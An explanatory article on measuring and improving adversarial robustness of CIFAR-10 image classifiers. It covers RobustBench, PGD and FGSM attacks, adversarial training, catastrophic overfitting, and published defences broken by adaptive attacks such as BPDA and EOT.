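# RobustBench and the progress of adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 since 2017

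## What robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 measures

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. Much of the research on it deals with image classifiers, and the usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs from 2009. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels and shows an airplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck, with 6,000 photographs per class. Researchers train a classifier on 50,000 of the images and test it on the other 10,000.

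Classifying unaltered CIFAR-10 images is a nearly solved task, as the best classifiers' error rate fell from about 21% in 2010 to 0.5% in 2021. Classifying them under attack is much harder. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) introduced a public leaderboard for accuracy under attack, where the best figure is now about 75%, up from 44% for the leading classifier of 2017. These percentages mean little unless the reader knows which alterations the attacker may make and how thoroughly the evaluation searched for ones that cause misclassification.

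### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named these altered inputs adversarial examples. They took an image that a network classified correctly and used the network's own error to search for the smallest change that would make the network assign it a wrong label of their choosing. The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied, and the changes were hard or impossible to see.

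Random noise reduces accuracy far less than crafted changes do. On handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the same team added noise with a standard deviation of 1. The digits were hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Crafted changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Some of the crafted images also fooled other networks, including ones trained on separate data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

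Robustness research looks for the worst case because random tests can miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it at once.

### What the attacker may do

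A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, the claim is either impossible or trivial to refute. An attacker with no limits, for example, could refute it by replacing an image of a cat with one of a dog.

In the standard CIFAR-10 setting the attacker wants any wrong label at all. The limit on the changes is the ℓ∞ budget, written ε, which is the most that any single pixel value may move. An image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker may move each of them by up to 8, so that a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. All 3,072 may move at once and in different directions, provided they stay between 0 and 255. Most programs rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, hence the usual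 notation ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. In symbols, the set of allowed changes to an image $x$ is

$$\Delta(x) = \{\delta : \max_j |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon,\ x+\delta \in [0,1]^{3072}\}.$$

Every image in this region looks much like the original, but the region contains too many images to test them all. If values change only in whole-number steps, each has up to 17 settings, which allows about $10^{3780}$ versions of a single photograph.

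Robust accuracy also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights and gradients, which show how the model's error responds to a small change in each pixel. The best-known example is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps to raise the error and returns to the allowed range after each. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Some attackers have even less access and must prepare their images on a substitute network. The difference can be large. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported that its CIFAR-10 network had 46% accuracy under white-box attack and 64% against attackers without access to the network.

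RobustBench uses the white-box setting, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Carlini and colleagues defend this choice with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A model that withstands every attacker with full knowledge also withstands those with less, but the reverse is not always true.

### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

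Let $f(x)$ be the label that a classifier assigns to image $x$, and let $(x_i, y_i)$ be the $n = 10{,}000$ test images with their true labels. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly:

$$A_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) = y_i\}.$$

Robust accuracy asks for the correct label under every allowed change:

$$A_{\text{robust}} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{for all } \delta \in \Delta(x_i)\}.$$

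Certified accuracy counts only the images for which somebody has a proof of that:

$$A_{\text{cert}} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : \text{a proof shows } f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{for all } \delta \in \Delta(x_i)\}.$$

Note that "no change" is itself an allowed change. An image that the classifier gets wrong from the start therefore counts as a failure in all three, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. If $A_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after a particular attack has done its work, the four numbers always stand in the order

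$$A_{\text{cert}} \le A_{\text{robust}} \le A_{\text{attack}} \le A_{\text{clean}}.$$

Robust accuracy is the quantity researchers care about most, but nobody knows how to compute it for a classifier of useful size.

### Why the exact number is out of reach

Most of these networks are built from ReLUs, units that output $\max(0, z)$, which is the input $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that even simple questions about such networks are NP-complete. No one has a method that solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

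Their argument turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them together. Give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and let it compute for each clause

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

where the $q$'s are the three parts of the clause. The result is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. Add up the results for all $n$ clauses, and the sum reaches $n$ only when the whole puzzle has a solution. Anyone with a fast way of deciding whether some input lifts the output that high could solve every such puzzle fast. Looking through the allowed versions of a photograph for one that lifts a wrong label's score above the right one is a question of the same kind.

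The published proof had gaps, partly because real inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) fixed these gaps and showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proved that approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any fixed factor is also NP-hard.

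These are all worst-case results. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) showed that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, some one-hidden-layer networks stay hard to verify exactly even after random noise is added to every weight, so the hardness does not always depend on carefully chosen weights. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

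Evidence that exact robustness checks are hard for trained networks comes from attempts to run them. Each ReLU is either on or off, and once all their states are fixed, a computer can quickly solve the linear problem that remains. But $k$ undecided ReLUs allow up to $2^k$ combinations of states. Katz and colleagues checked aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, and their slowest robustness check, for one input at one budget, took about four hours.

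Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, got much further. They first computed which ReLUs cannot change state within the budget, then searched only over the others. The number of undecided ReLUs depends heavily on training. In a comparison of two classifiers of digits with identical designs and 4,804 ReLUs each, one had about 121 undecided per image and took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, while the other had about 546 and took 136 seconds.

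They also measured robust accuracy almost exactly on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs, they placed it between 22.40% and 22.71%, with the gap due to images on which the solver reached its 20-minute limit. However, the network had been trained to be easy to verify, and its clean accuracy of 27% was too low for practical use. Croce and colleagues consider exact methods unable to scale to the models that matter.

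### Bounds from above and below

Researchers instead bound the true value from above and below. If an attack finds an allowed change that produces a wrong label, the classifier is not robust on that image, and anyone can confirm this by rerunning the classifier on the changed image. If the attack finds nothing, the classifier may be robust on that image, or the attack may have missed a change that works. Accuracy under attack counts both cases as correct, so it is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

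Proofs, by contrast, give a lower bound on robust accuracy, called certified accuracy. Methods practical for larger networks use a larger, simpler set that contains every output the allowed changes can produce. If nothing in that set leads to a wrong label, the image is safe. If something does, it may be an output that no real image produces, so the method cannot certify the image even though it may be safe.

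A hypothetical classifier labels 8,700 of the 10,000 test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 87%. A strong attack makes it mislabel 4,300 of these, and a proof method certifies 3,000 of the others as robust.

| What happened to the image | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 1,300 |
| Broken by the attack | 4,300 |
| Neither broken nor proved safe | 1,400 |
| Proved safe | 3,000 |

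Under the attack, the model still classifies 4,400 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and 3,000 of those are proven robust, so its robust accuracy lies between 30% and 44%. The exact figure is unknown because a better attack could break all, some or none of the other 1,400.

If the developers of this classifier had used a weaker attack that broke only 2,000 images, they would have reported (8,700 − 2,000) / 10,000, or 67%. The classifier would be the same. The extra 23 points come from images for which a change that fools the classifier exists, but the weaker attack didn't find it. This is awkward for a benchmark, because a weaker attack gives a higher score and the people who run the attack are often the people who built the defence. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most papers proposing defences were quickly shown to be incorrect.

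Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact robust accuracy of some networks, which shows how much PGD can overestimate it. For one digit classifier with a budget of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, PGD gave 95.89% and the true value was 95.62%, a harmless difference. For a classifier of the same design trained and tested with a budget of 0.4, PGD gave 60.78% and the true value was 51.02%. Lower bounds can be even looser. For another digit classifier, the best earlier proofs covered 65% of the test images and the new solver raised this to 69%, while the strongest search found no adversarial examples for 86%.

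Croce and colleagues rank models only by upper bounds on robust accuracy. They argue that attacks usually give estimates much closer to the true value than proofs do, especially for models that weren't trained for certification. That seems right for the models they list. It also means that a new attack can lower a model's listed robust accuracy, but no later test of the same model can raise it. Newer attacks have since lowered the 46% that Mądry's team reported to the 44% quoted above.

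### Why this dataset and this budget

CIFAR-10 became a popular benchmark partly because its images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so researchers can train and attack many models quickly. It also left plenty of room for improvement. When Mądry and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, their digit classifier already reached 89% against the attacks used on it. They published their code and challenged others to break both networks. After that, researchers commonly tried every new attack on a few public models, so much so that Croce and colleagues worried that some attacks had become overfitted to those models.

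Croce and colleagues also adopted the budgets already established in the literature, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Using the same budget for every model on a dataset matters more than its exact value, because a smaller budget can only raise a model's robust accuracy, so results at different budgets are not comparable.

Few people defend the ℓ∞ budget as a realistic model of attackers. A human would hardly notice if a photograph were shifted sideways by one pixel, but the shift can change values along every sharp edge by far more than the 8 that the budget allows. Croce and colleagues call robustness to changes within the budget necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues similarly describe the setting as highly limited, but argue that a model that fails in it will almost certainly fail in more realistic ones, and that the setting is precise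 enough for others to test a claim.

Robust accuracy also depends on the assumption that no allowed change alters an image's true label, because it compares the classifier's label for the altered image with $y_i$, the true label of the original. According to Croce and colleagues, researchers chose the thresholds so that the true label "should stay the same". At 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, this is plausible for most photographs, but people would label some attacked CIFAR-10 images differently from the originals. On those images, a classifier counts as robust only if it keeps the original label, even though that label no longer fits.

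## Madry et al. (2017) and training on attacked images

The leading classifier of 2017 came from adversarial training, in which a program attacks the training images and the network learns to label the attacked versions correctly. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) traces the method to 2014 work by Goodfellow and colleagues, who used a single-step attack. Mądry and colleagues switched to a stronger attack with many steps and expressed the goal of the training as an optimisation problem.

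### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make a network's average loss small. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the true label $y$. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on the worst allowed version of each image:

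$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and $(x, y)$ is an image with its true label, drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of such pairs. The change δ must lie in $\Delta(x)$, the set of changes within the budget. The $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, taken in practice over the training images. The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker chooses δ after the trainer has fixed θ, as in the white-box setting.

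A small value of ρ would guarantee that an attacker can break few images. A misclassified image has a true-label probability of at most one half, and hence a loss of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The share of images that an attacker can break is therefore at most $\rho / 0.69$, so a ρ of 0.07 would limit it to about 10%. But nobody can compute the inner maximum for a large network, so a trainer can only run an attack, which may not come close to that maximum.

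### FGSM and PGD

The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{FGSM}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient $\nabla_x L$. It adds 8 to each image value where the gradient is positive and subtracts 8 where it is negative. If the loss were a linear function of the image, no allowed change could increase it more. But the loss of a deep network curves, so a direction that raises it at the original image may lower it a few units away.

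PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start at a random point $x^0$ within the budget around $x$.
2. Move every value by a step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project, which means returning any value that has left the allowed range to the nearest end of it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times.

In one line, with Π for the projection,

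$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

A classifier for images of just two pixels, with brightness $a$ and $b$, is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose it computes the score $s = 0.1a - 0.2b - 0.2$ and answers "cat" if $s$ is positive and "dog" otherwise. For a picture of a cat, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, and its gradient is

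$$\nabla L = -\frac{1}{1+e^{s}}\,(0.1,\ -0.2).$$

The fraction is positive whatever the score, so the signs are always (−, +), and the attacker should darken the first pixel and brighten the second. The original picture is (120, 50), so the first pixel can range from 112 to 128 and the second from 42 to 58. In this example, the random start is (125, 47) and the step size is 6.

| Stage | Pixels | Score | Loss |
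|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (120, 50) | 1.8 | 0.15 |
| Random start | (125, 47) | 2.9 | 0.05 |
| After step 1 | (119, 53) | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| Step 2, before projection | (113, 59) | −0.7 | 1.10 |
| Step 2, after projection | (113, 58) | −0.5 | 0.97 |

The random start makes the picture look more like a cat. The first step undoes this and the second changes the answer to "dog", although the projection has to bring the second pixel back from 59 to 58. FGSM would have gone straight from the original to (112, 58), the worst point in the region, with a score of −0.6. PGD therefore has no advantage on a linear classifier. Its extra steps help only where the signs of the gradient change within the budget.

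### Why training against one step had failed

At a budget of 8 they do change, and a network trained against FGSM can exploit this. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network in three ways and attacked each version:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Images attacked with FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
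| Images attacked with PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network classified FGSM-attacked images more accurately than clean ones, which is a bad sign. FGSM uses the true label to compute its change and can produce only one version of each image for a given set of weights. The network can learn to infer the label from the change itself, an effect called label leaking, without learning to resist other changes. PGD attacks fooled this network on every test image. With smaller perturbation budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to be a reasonable training attack.

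Testing with FGSM alone had hidden such failures before. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on the 0-to-1 scale. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could score that high against the strongest attack.

### Why PGD might be enough

Training against PGD could fail the same way, with the network learning to resist only PGD. To see how likely this was, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. Any changes far more damaging than the ones PGD finds would therefore have to be hard to reach by following gradients.

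They conjectured from this that a network that resists PGD should also resist all other first-order attacks, meaning those that use only gradients of the loss. They could not rule out isolated points with much higher loss that gradients do not lead to.

The experiment supports the conjecture less firmly than the number of restarts suggests, because all the runs used the same loss function and the same kind of step. If those were poorly chosen, all 100,000 runs could end at similar losses that are too low. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later found this problem to some degree on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, where PGD with fixed step sizes levelled off at a lower loss than a variant that adjusts its step size. Runs with similar losses can also have different outcomes, since a small difference is enough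 to change how an image near the decision boundary is classified. On handwritten digits, using 20 restarts instead of one lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%.

There was also a question about the outer minimum. The trainer needs to know how the worst-case loss responds to a change in the weights, although the worst δ itself moves when the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, says that this movement can be ignored. If $\delta^*$ is the only maximiser, then

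$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

So it is enough to find the worst image, hold it fixed and do an ordinary training step on it. The theorem requires a smooth loss and a true maximum, but ReLUs put kinks in the loss and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues answered that training almost never lands exactly on a kink, and that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region around it. Their better evidence is that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training.

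### The CIFAR-10 experiment

The network was a residual network, a convolutional design in which blocks of layers add their output to their input. Its layers were ten times wider than in the standard version. Mądry and colleagues trained it on randomly cropped and flipped images. For each batch, they ran seven PGD steps of size 2 from a new random start, then updated the weights using the attacked images. Seven steps can move a pixel value by 14, enough to get from the original to the limit of 8 and to reverse some steps in the wrong direction. They considered several restarts per batch unnecessary because every image comes up again later in training with a new random start.

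The table in Madry et al. covers white-box attacks and attacks prepared on two substitute networks. CW stands for an attack that replaces the cross-entropy loss with one by Carlini and Wagner, based on the gap between the true label's score and the highest score among the wrong labels.

| Attack | On the network itself | From a separately trained copy | From a copy trained on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
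| FGSM | 56.1% | 67.0% | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 64.2% | 86.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | not reported | not reported |
| CW, 30 steps | 46.8% | 78.7% | not reported |

The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images. It fell to 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and to 45.8% when that attack ran for 20 steps, so the network was somewhat less robust than the seven-step result suggested. Attacked images made using an ordinarily trained network lowered accuracy by less than two points from the clean figure.

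Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy, since the same network reached 95.2% with ordinary training. The loss was larger for the narrow version, which had 79.4% clean accuracy and 43.7% under 20-step PGD after adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues explain the benefit of width geometrically. A simple boundary may be enough to separate the training images as points, but a robust classifier has to keep a whole box around each point on the correct side, which takes a more complicated boundary and therefore a larger network. Very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image.

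### The public challenge and the later score

Madry's team called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" and invited others to lower it further with new attacks. In July 2017, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) published the training code and network design in *cifar10 challenge* but kept the weights of one trained model secret. They posted a cryptographic hash of the model file so that others could check it hadn't been swapped. Contestants had to submit altered versions of all the test images, within the usual perturbation budget. When the black-box round ended, its table held only the organisers' own entries, the strongest of which reduced the model's accuracy to 63.39%.

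In December 2017, Madry et al. released the model's weights and opened the contest to white-box attacks. Their own 20-step PGD attack reduced the model's accuracy to 47.04%. By August 2018, PGD with ten random restarts had lowered this to 45.21%, and a new method called Distributionally Adversarial Attack had lowered it to 44.71%. Running the original attack more often therefore achieved most of the new method's improvement.

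RobustBench now lists the model with 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, its standard set of four attacks. The paper reports a slightly different clean accuracy, 87.3%, so RobustBench may not have tested exactly the same weights. If it did, the model's measured robust accuracy has fallen 1.8 points from the 2017 figure of 45.8%, or 3.0 points from the challenge's first white-box entry.

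This is a very small fall for a defence of that age. When Croce and Hein retested more than 50 models in 2020, 13 of them lost over 10 points. Mądry's conjecture about first-order attackers has thus held up well for this network, better than one might have expected from experiments with a single family of attacks. But the term "security guarantee" in the paper was too strong, because no one has proved that the true value is close to 44%. In a copy of the leaderboard from April 2026, the model ranks 79th of 99, mostly because later teams trained better networks.

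### The cost, and cheaper training

An ordinary training step sends a batch of images forward through the network once and sends the error back once to compute the gradient. Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass. With seven PGD steps, every weight update takes eight of these passes instead of one, so training a larger network or using more images takes eight times as much computation as it would in ordinary training.

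The obvious saving is to return to one-step attacks and find some way to stop the network from cheating. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter got FGSM training to work by starting from a random point, and RobustBench credits their model with 43.21%, less than a point below Mądry's, on a smaller network. Pan and Yao have since compared more than 20 fast methods on one network design, ResNet-18, with 100 passes through the training data, three runs each and no extra images. Some of their CIFAR-10 results, measured with AutoAttack, are:

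| Training method | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 1,902 s |
| LIET | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 2,605 s |
| NuAT | 50.1% ± 0.2 | 2,937 s |
| PGD | 44.3% ± 0.1 | 6,954 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 7,027 s |

NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs for the clean and the attacked image. LIET, which Pan and Yao developed with colleagues, removes label information during training. Both beat plain PGD training by almost six points, but Pan and Yao also gave the fast methods weight averaging, in which the final network uses a running average of the weights from training. PGD training with the same averaging is slightly ahead of both. On CIFAR-10, the fast methods achieve nearly the same robustness in about 40% of the time. NuAT falls much further behind on CIFAR-100, a similar but harder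 dataset with 100 classes, where it reaches 14.4%, compared with 26.9% for PGD with averaging.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The large spread for FGSM with a random start comes from runs with catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the one-step attack. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually.

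Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse during plain FGSM training. Accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, a single pass through the training data. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, it fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The direction of the FGSM step had largely agreed with that of PGD, but became unrelated to it. The training attack then no longer did any harm, so the network was in effect training on clean images. Weak tests missed the collapse. Under PGD with only three steps, measured accuracy rose to 86%.

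This probably happened to Mądry's FGSM-trained networks, which scored 95% under FGSM and 0% under PGD. Plain FGSM training can still score 37% in Pan and Yao's comparison because they keep the checkpoint that did best under 10-step PGD on held-out images, which was saved before the collapse.

Researchers describe the cause differently and may disagree about it. The thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an early symptom, a few training images on which the attack step lowers the loss instead of raising it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the failure to a backdoor, where a network has learned to respond to a planted trigger. Most of the remedies that *SORA* (2026) surveys change the attack or the loss, for example by adding random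 noise or adapting the step size during training.

Pan works on the weights instead. On a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69 to 77%, so minimizing the loss does almost nothing to reverse the collapse. The averaged weights stayed robust throughout, at 44 to 46%, so Pan's program resets the network to them whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value. The reset has to happen quickly, because the average can deteriorate too. With a threshold of 10 points, one run reset an epoch later, after the average had deteriorated, and ended at 7.9% instead of 50.6%.

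Pan combined the reset with a stronger one-step method that collapsed in half of its runs without the reset. All four runs with the reset avoided collapse and averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack. This matched PGD with weight averaging in about half the training time. But Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The reset also depends on detecting the drop, and in one failed run without the reset, accuracy on the held-out images stayed high while robustness on the test images disappeared.

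## Defences that failed when attacks were tailored to them

The FGSM-trained networks looked robust until someone attacked them with PGD, but PGD can also make a weak defence look robust. It uses the gradient to find harmful changes, and some defences make the gradient useless without removing those changes. Researchers call this gradient masking. To get past it, they study how a particular defence works and design an attack for it, called an adaptive attack. Between 2018 and 2020, two teams used such attacks to show that about 20 published defences were weaker than their developers had reported.

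### A classifier that rounds its input

The earlier two-pixel classifier computes the score $s = 0.1a - 0.2b - 0.2$ and answers "cat" if $s$ is positive and "dog" otherwise. Its developer now rounds both pixel values to the nearest multiple of 10 before computing the score, hoping to erase an attacker's small changes.

The picture of a cat at (120, 50) still scores 1.8. Suppose PGD starts from (123, 47), which rounds to (120, 50). A tiny change to either pixel does not change the rounded values, so the score stays the same and the gradient is zero. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps (115, 125 and so on), where it does not exist. PGD multiplies its step size by the sign of the gradient, which is zero, so it stays at (123, 47) however many steps it takes. The test then counts the picture as robust.

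But the point (112, 58) is within the budget of 8 and rounds to (110, 60), which scores −1.2, a clear "dog". Without rounding, the same point scores −0.6, so the defence makes this mistake worse.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can keep it when computing the score but pretend, when computing the gradient, that it changes nothing. The signs are then (−, +) as before, and steps of 6 reach the wrong answer quickly:

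| Stage | Pixels | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | (123, 47) | (120, 50) | 1.8 |
| After step 1 | (117, 53) | (120, 50) | 1.8 |
| After step 2 and projection | (112, 58) | (110, 60) | −1.2 |

An attacker without gradients would also succeed by trying larger changes. Brightening the second pixel to 58 is enough, since (120, 60) scores −0.2. Plain PGD could also succeed by luck in this example, because about 15% of random starts land on a picture that the classifier gets wrong. Such luck is rare when a picture has 3,072 values instead of two.

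### Nine defences from ICLR 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed robustness to white-box attacks without proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits the developers had set.

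Six of the nine used CIFAR-10. In the table, a dash means that Athalye and colleagues give no claimed accuracy. The claimed accuracy for Mądry's network comes from his team's own paper.

| Defence | Budget | Claimed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 0.031 | — | 0% |
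| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.031 | — | 5% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry) | 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

Two other defences were tested on ImageNet, which has larger photographs. One transformed the image before classification, and its accuracy fell from over 60% to 0%. The other resized and padded the image at random and fell from 32.8% to 0%. Defense-GAN, a defence for handwritten digits, was the only one to be broken just partially, and it kept 55%.

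Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an image's distances to its neighbours are distributed inside the network. Its developers proposed it as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence. Athalye and colleagues evaded a detector based on this measure without needing an adaptive attack. They made images that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, and the detector passed 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

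Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack from 47% to 30%. The developers had trained the network against their own attack, which was too weak to prepare it for a stronger one.

Adversarial training survived because it changes only the network's weights. It adds no rounding, randomness or long cleaning process between the image and the label, so PGD gets useful gradients and does fool the network on many images. Mądry's team had also run all the checks for gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend. Changing only the weights doesn't guarantee that gradients stay useful, though, since FGSM training does the same and its networks still learned to mask their gradients. Cascade adversarial training, a related method, also survived, but its claim was much more modest. Its developers had already tested it with a strong attack and reported 16%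 accuracy at half the usual perturbation budget, where Mądry's method keeps over 70%.

### Three ways to lose the gradient

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design rather than from training. They distinguish three causes and describe how an attack can overcome each.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence contains a jump, as in the rounding example, or an unstable calculation. Thermometer encoding is a kind of rounding. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into the string 1111110000, which stays the same until the value crosses the next threshold. The remedy is the trick from the toy example, which Athalye and colleagues call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If the defence first applies a step $g$ that changes the image little, and then a classifier $f$, the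 attacker uses

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

The attack runs the real defence in the forward pass but treats $g$ as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with gradual ramps. Because the gradient is approximate, each step is slightly off course and the attack needs more steps. The forward pass must still use the real defence. When they used the approximation in both passes, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely.

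**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices each time they classify an image. A gradient for one random choice may be useless for the next. The remedy, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over several draws $t_1, \dots, t_n$ of the random step before moving the image:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

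Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks a randomised defence by averaging gradients over many random draws. Against stochastic activation pruning, which switches off some of the network's units at random, it needed only ten draws per step. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed the random resizing defence, had called it "computationally impossible" for an attack to account for so many random choices. EOT produced images that fooled the defended classifier ten times out of ten.

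**Vanishing or exploding gradients** appear when a defence processes the image in a long loop. The gradient is a product of one factor per pass, so after 100 passes a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 multiplies it by nearly 14,000. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN have this problem. They use a generative model, which has learned what typical images look like, to replace the input with a similar but more typical image. Later defences revived the idea with diffusion models.

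The attacker can avoid the loop by writing the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only images that the cleaning step $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attacker then adjusts $z$ using gradients computed through $f(h(z))$. Against Defense-GAN, $h$ was the defence's own image generator, and it could produce digits that looked right and fooled the classifier. These digits would defeat the defence if its cleaning step worked perfectly. The actual step was imprecise and altered them, so Athalye and colleagues had to use BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time. They also used BPDA on PixelDefend.

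### Warning signs

The 2019 guidance by Carlini and colleagues lists results that should make a developer suspect a flaw in the attack before trusting the defence. These warning signs follow from simple logic about what a stronger attacker can do.

| Warning sign | Why it points to a faulty attack |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | Extra steps give more chances to find a harmful change, so the longer attack is probably stuck. |
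| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and could simply ignore the gradients. |
| Random noise breaks images that the gradient attack missed | Those changes were within the budget, so the search should have found them. |
| A larger budget does not lower accuracy | The larger region contains the smaller one, so every change that worked before still works. |
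| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class. |
| Doubling the number of steps lowers accuracy | The attack had stopped too early. |

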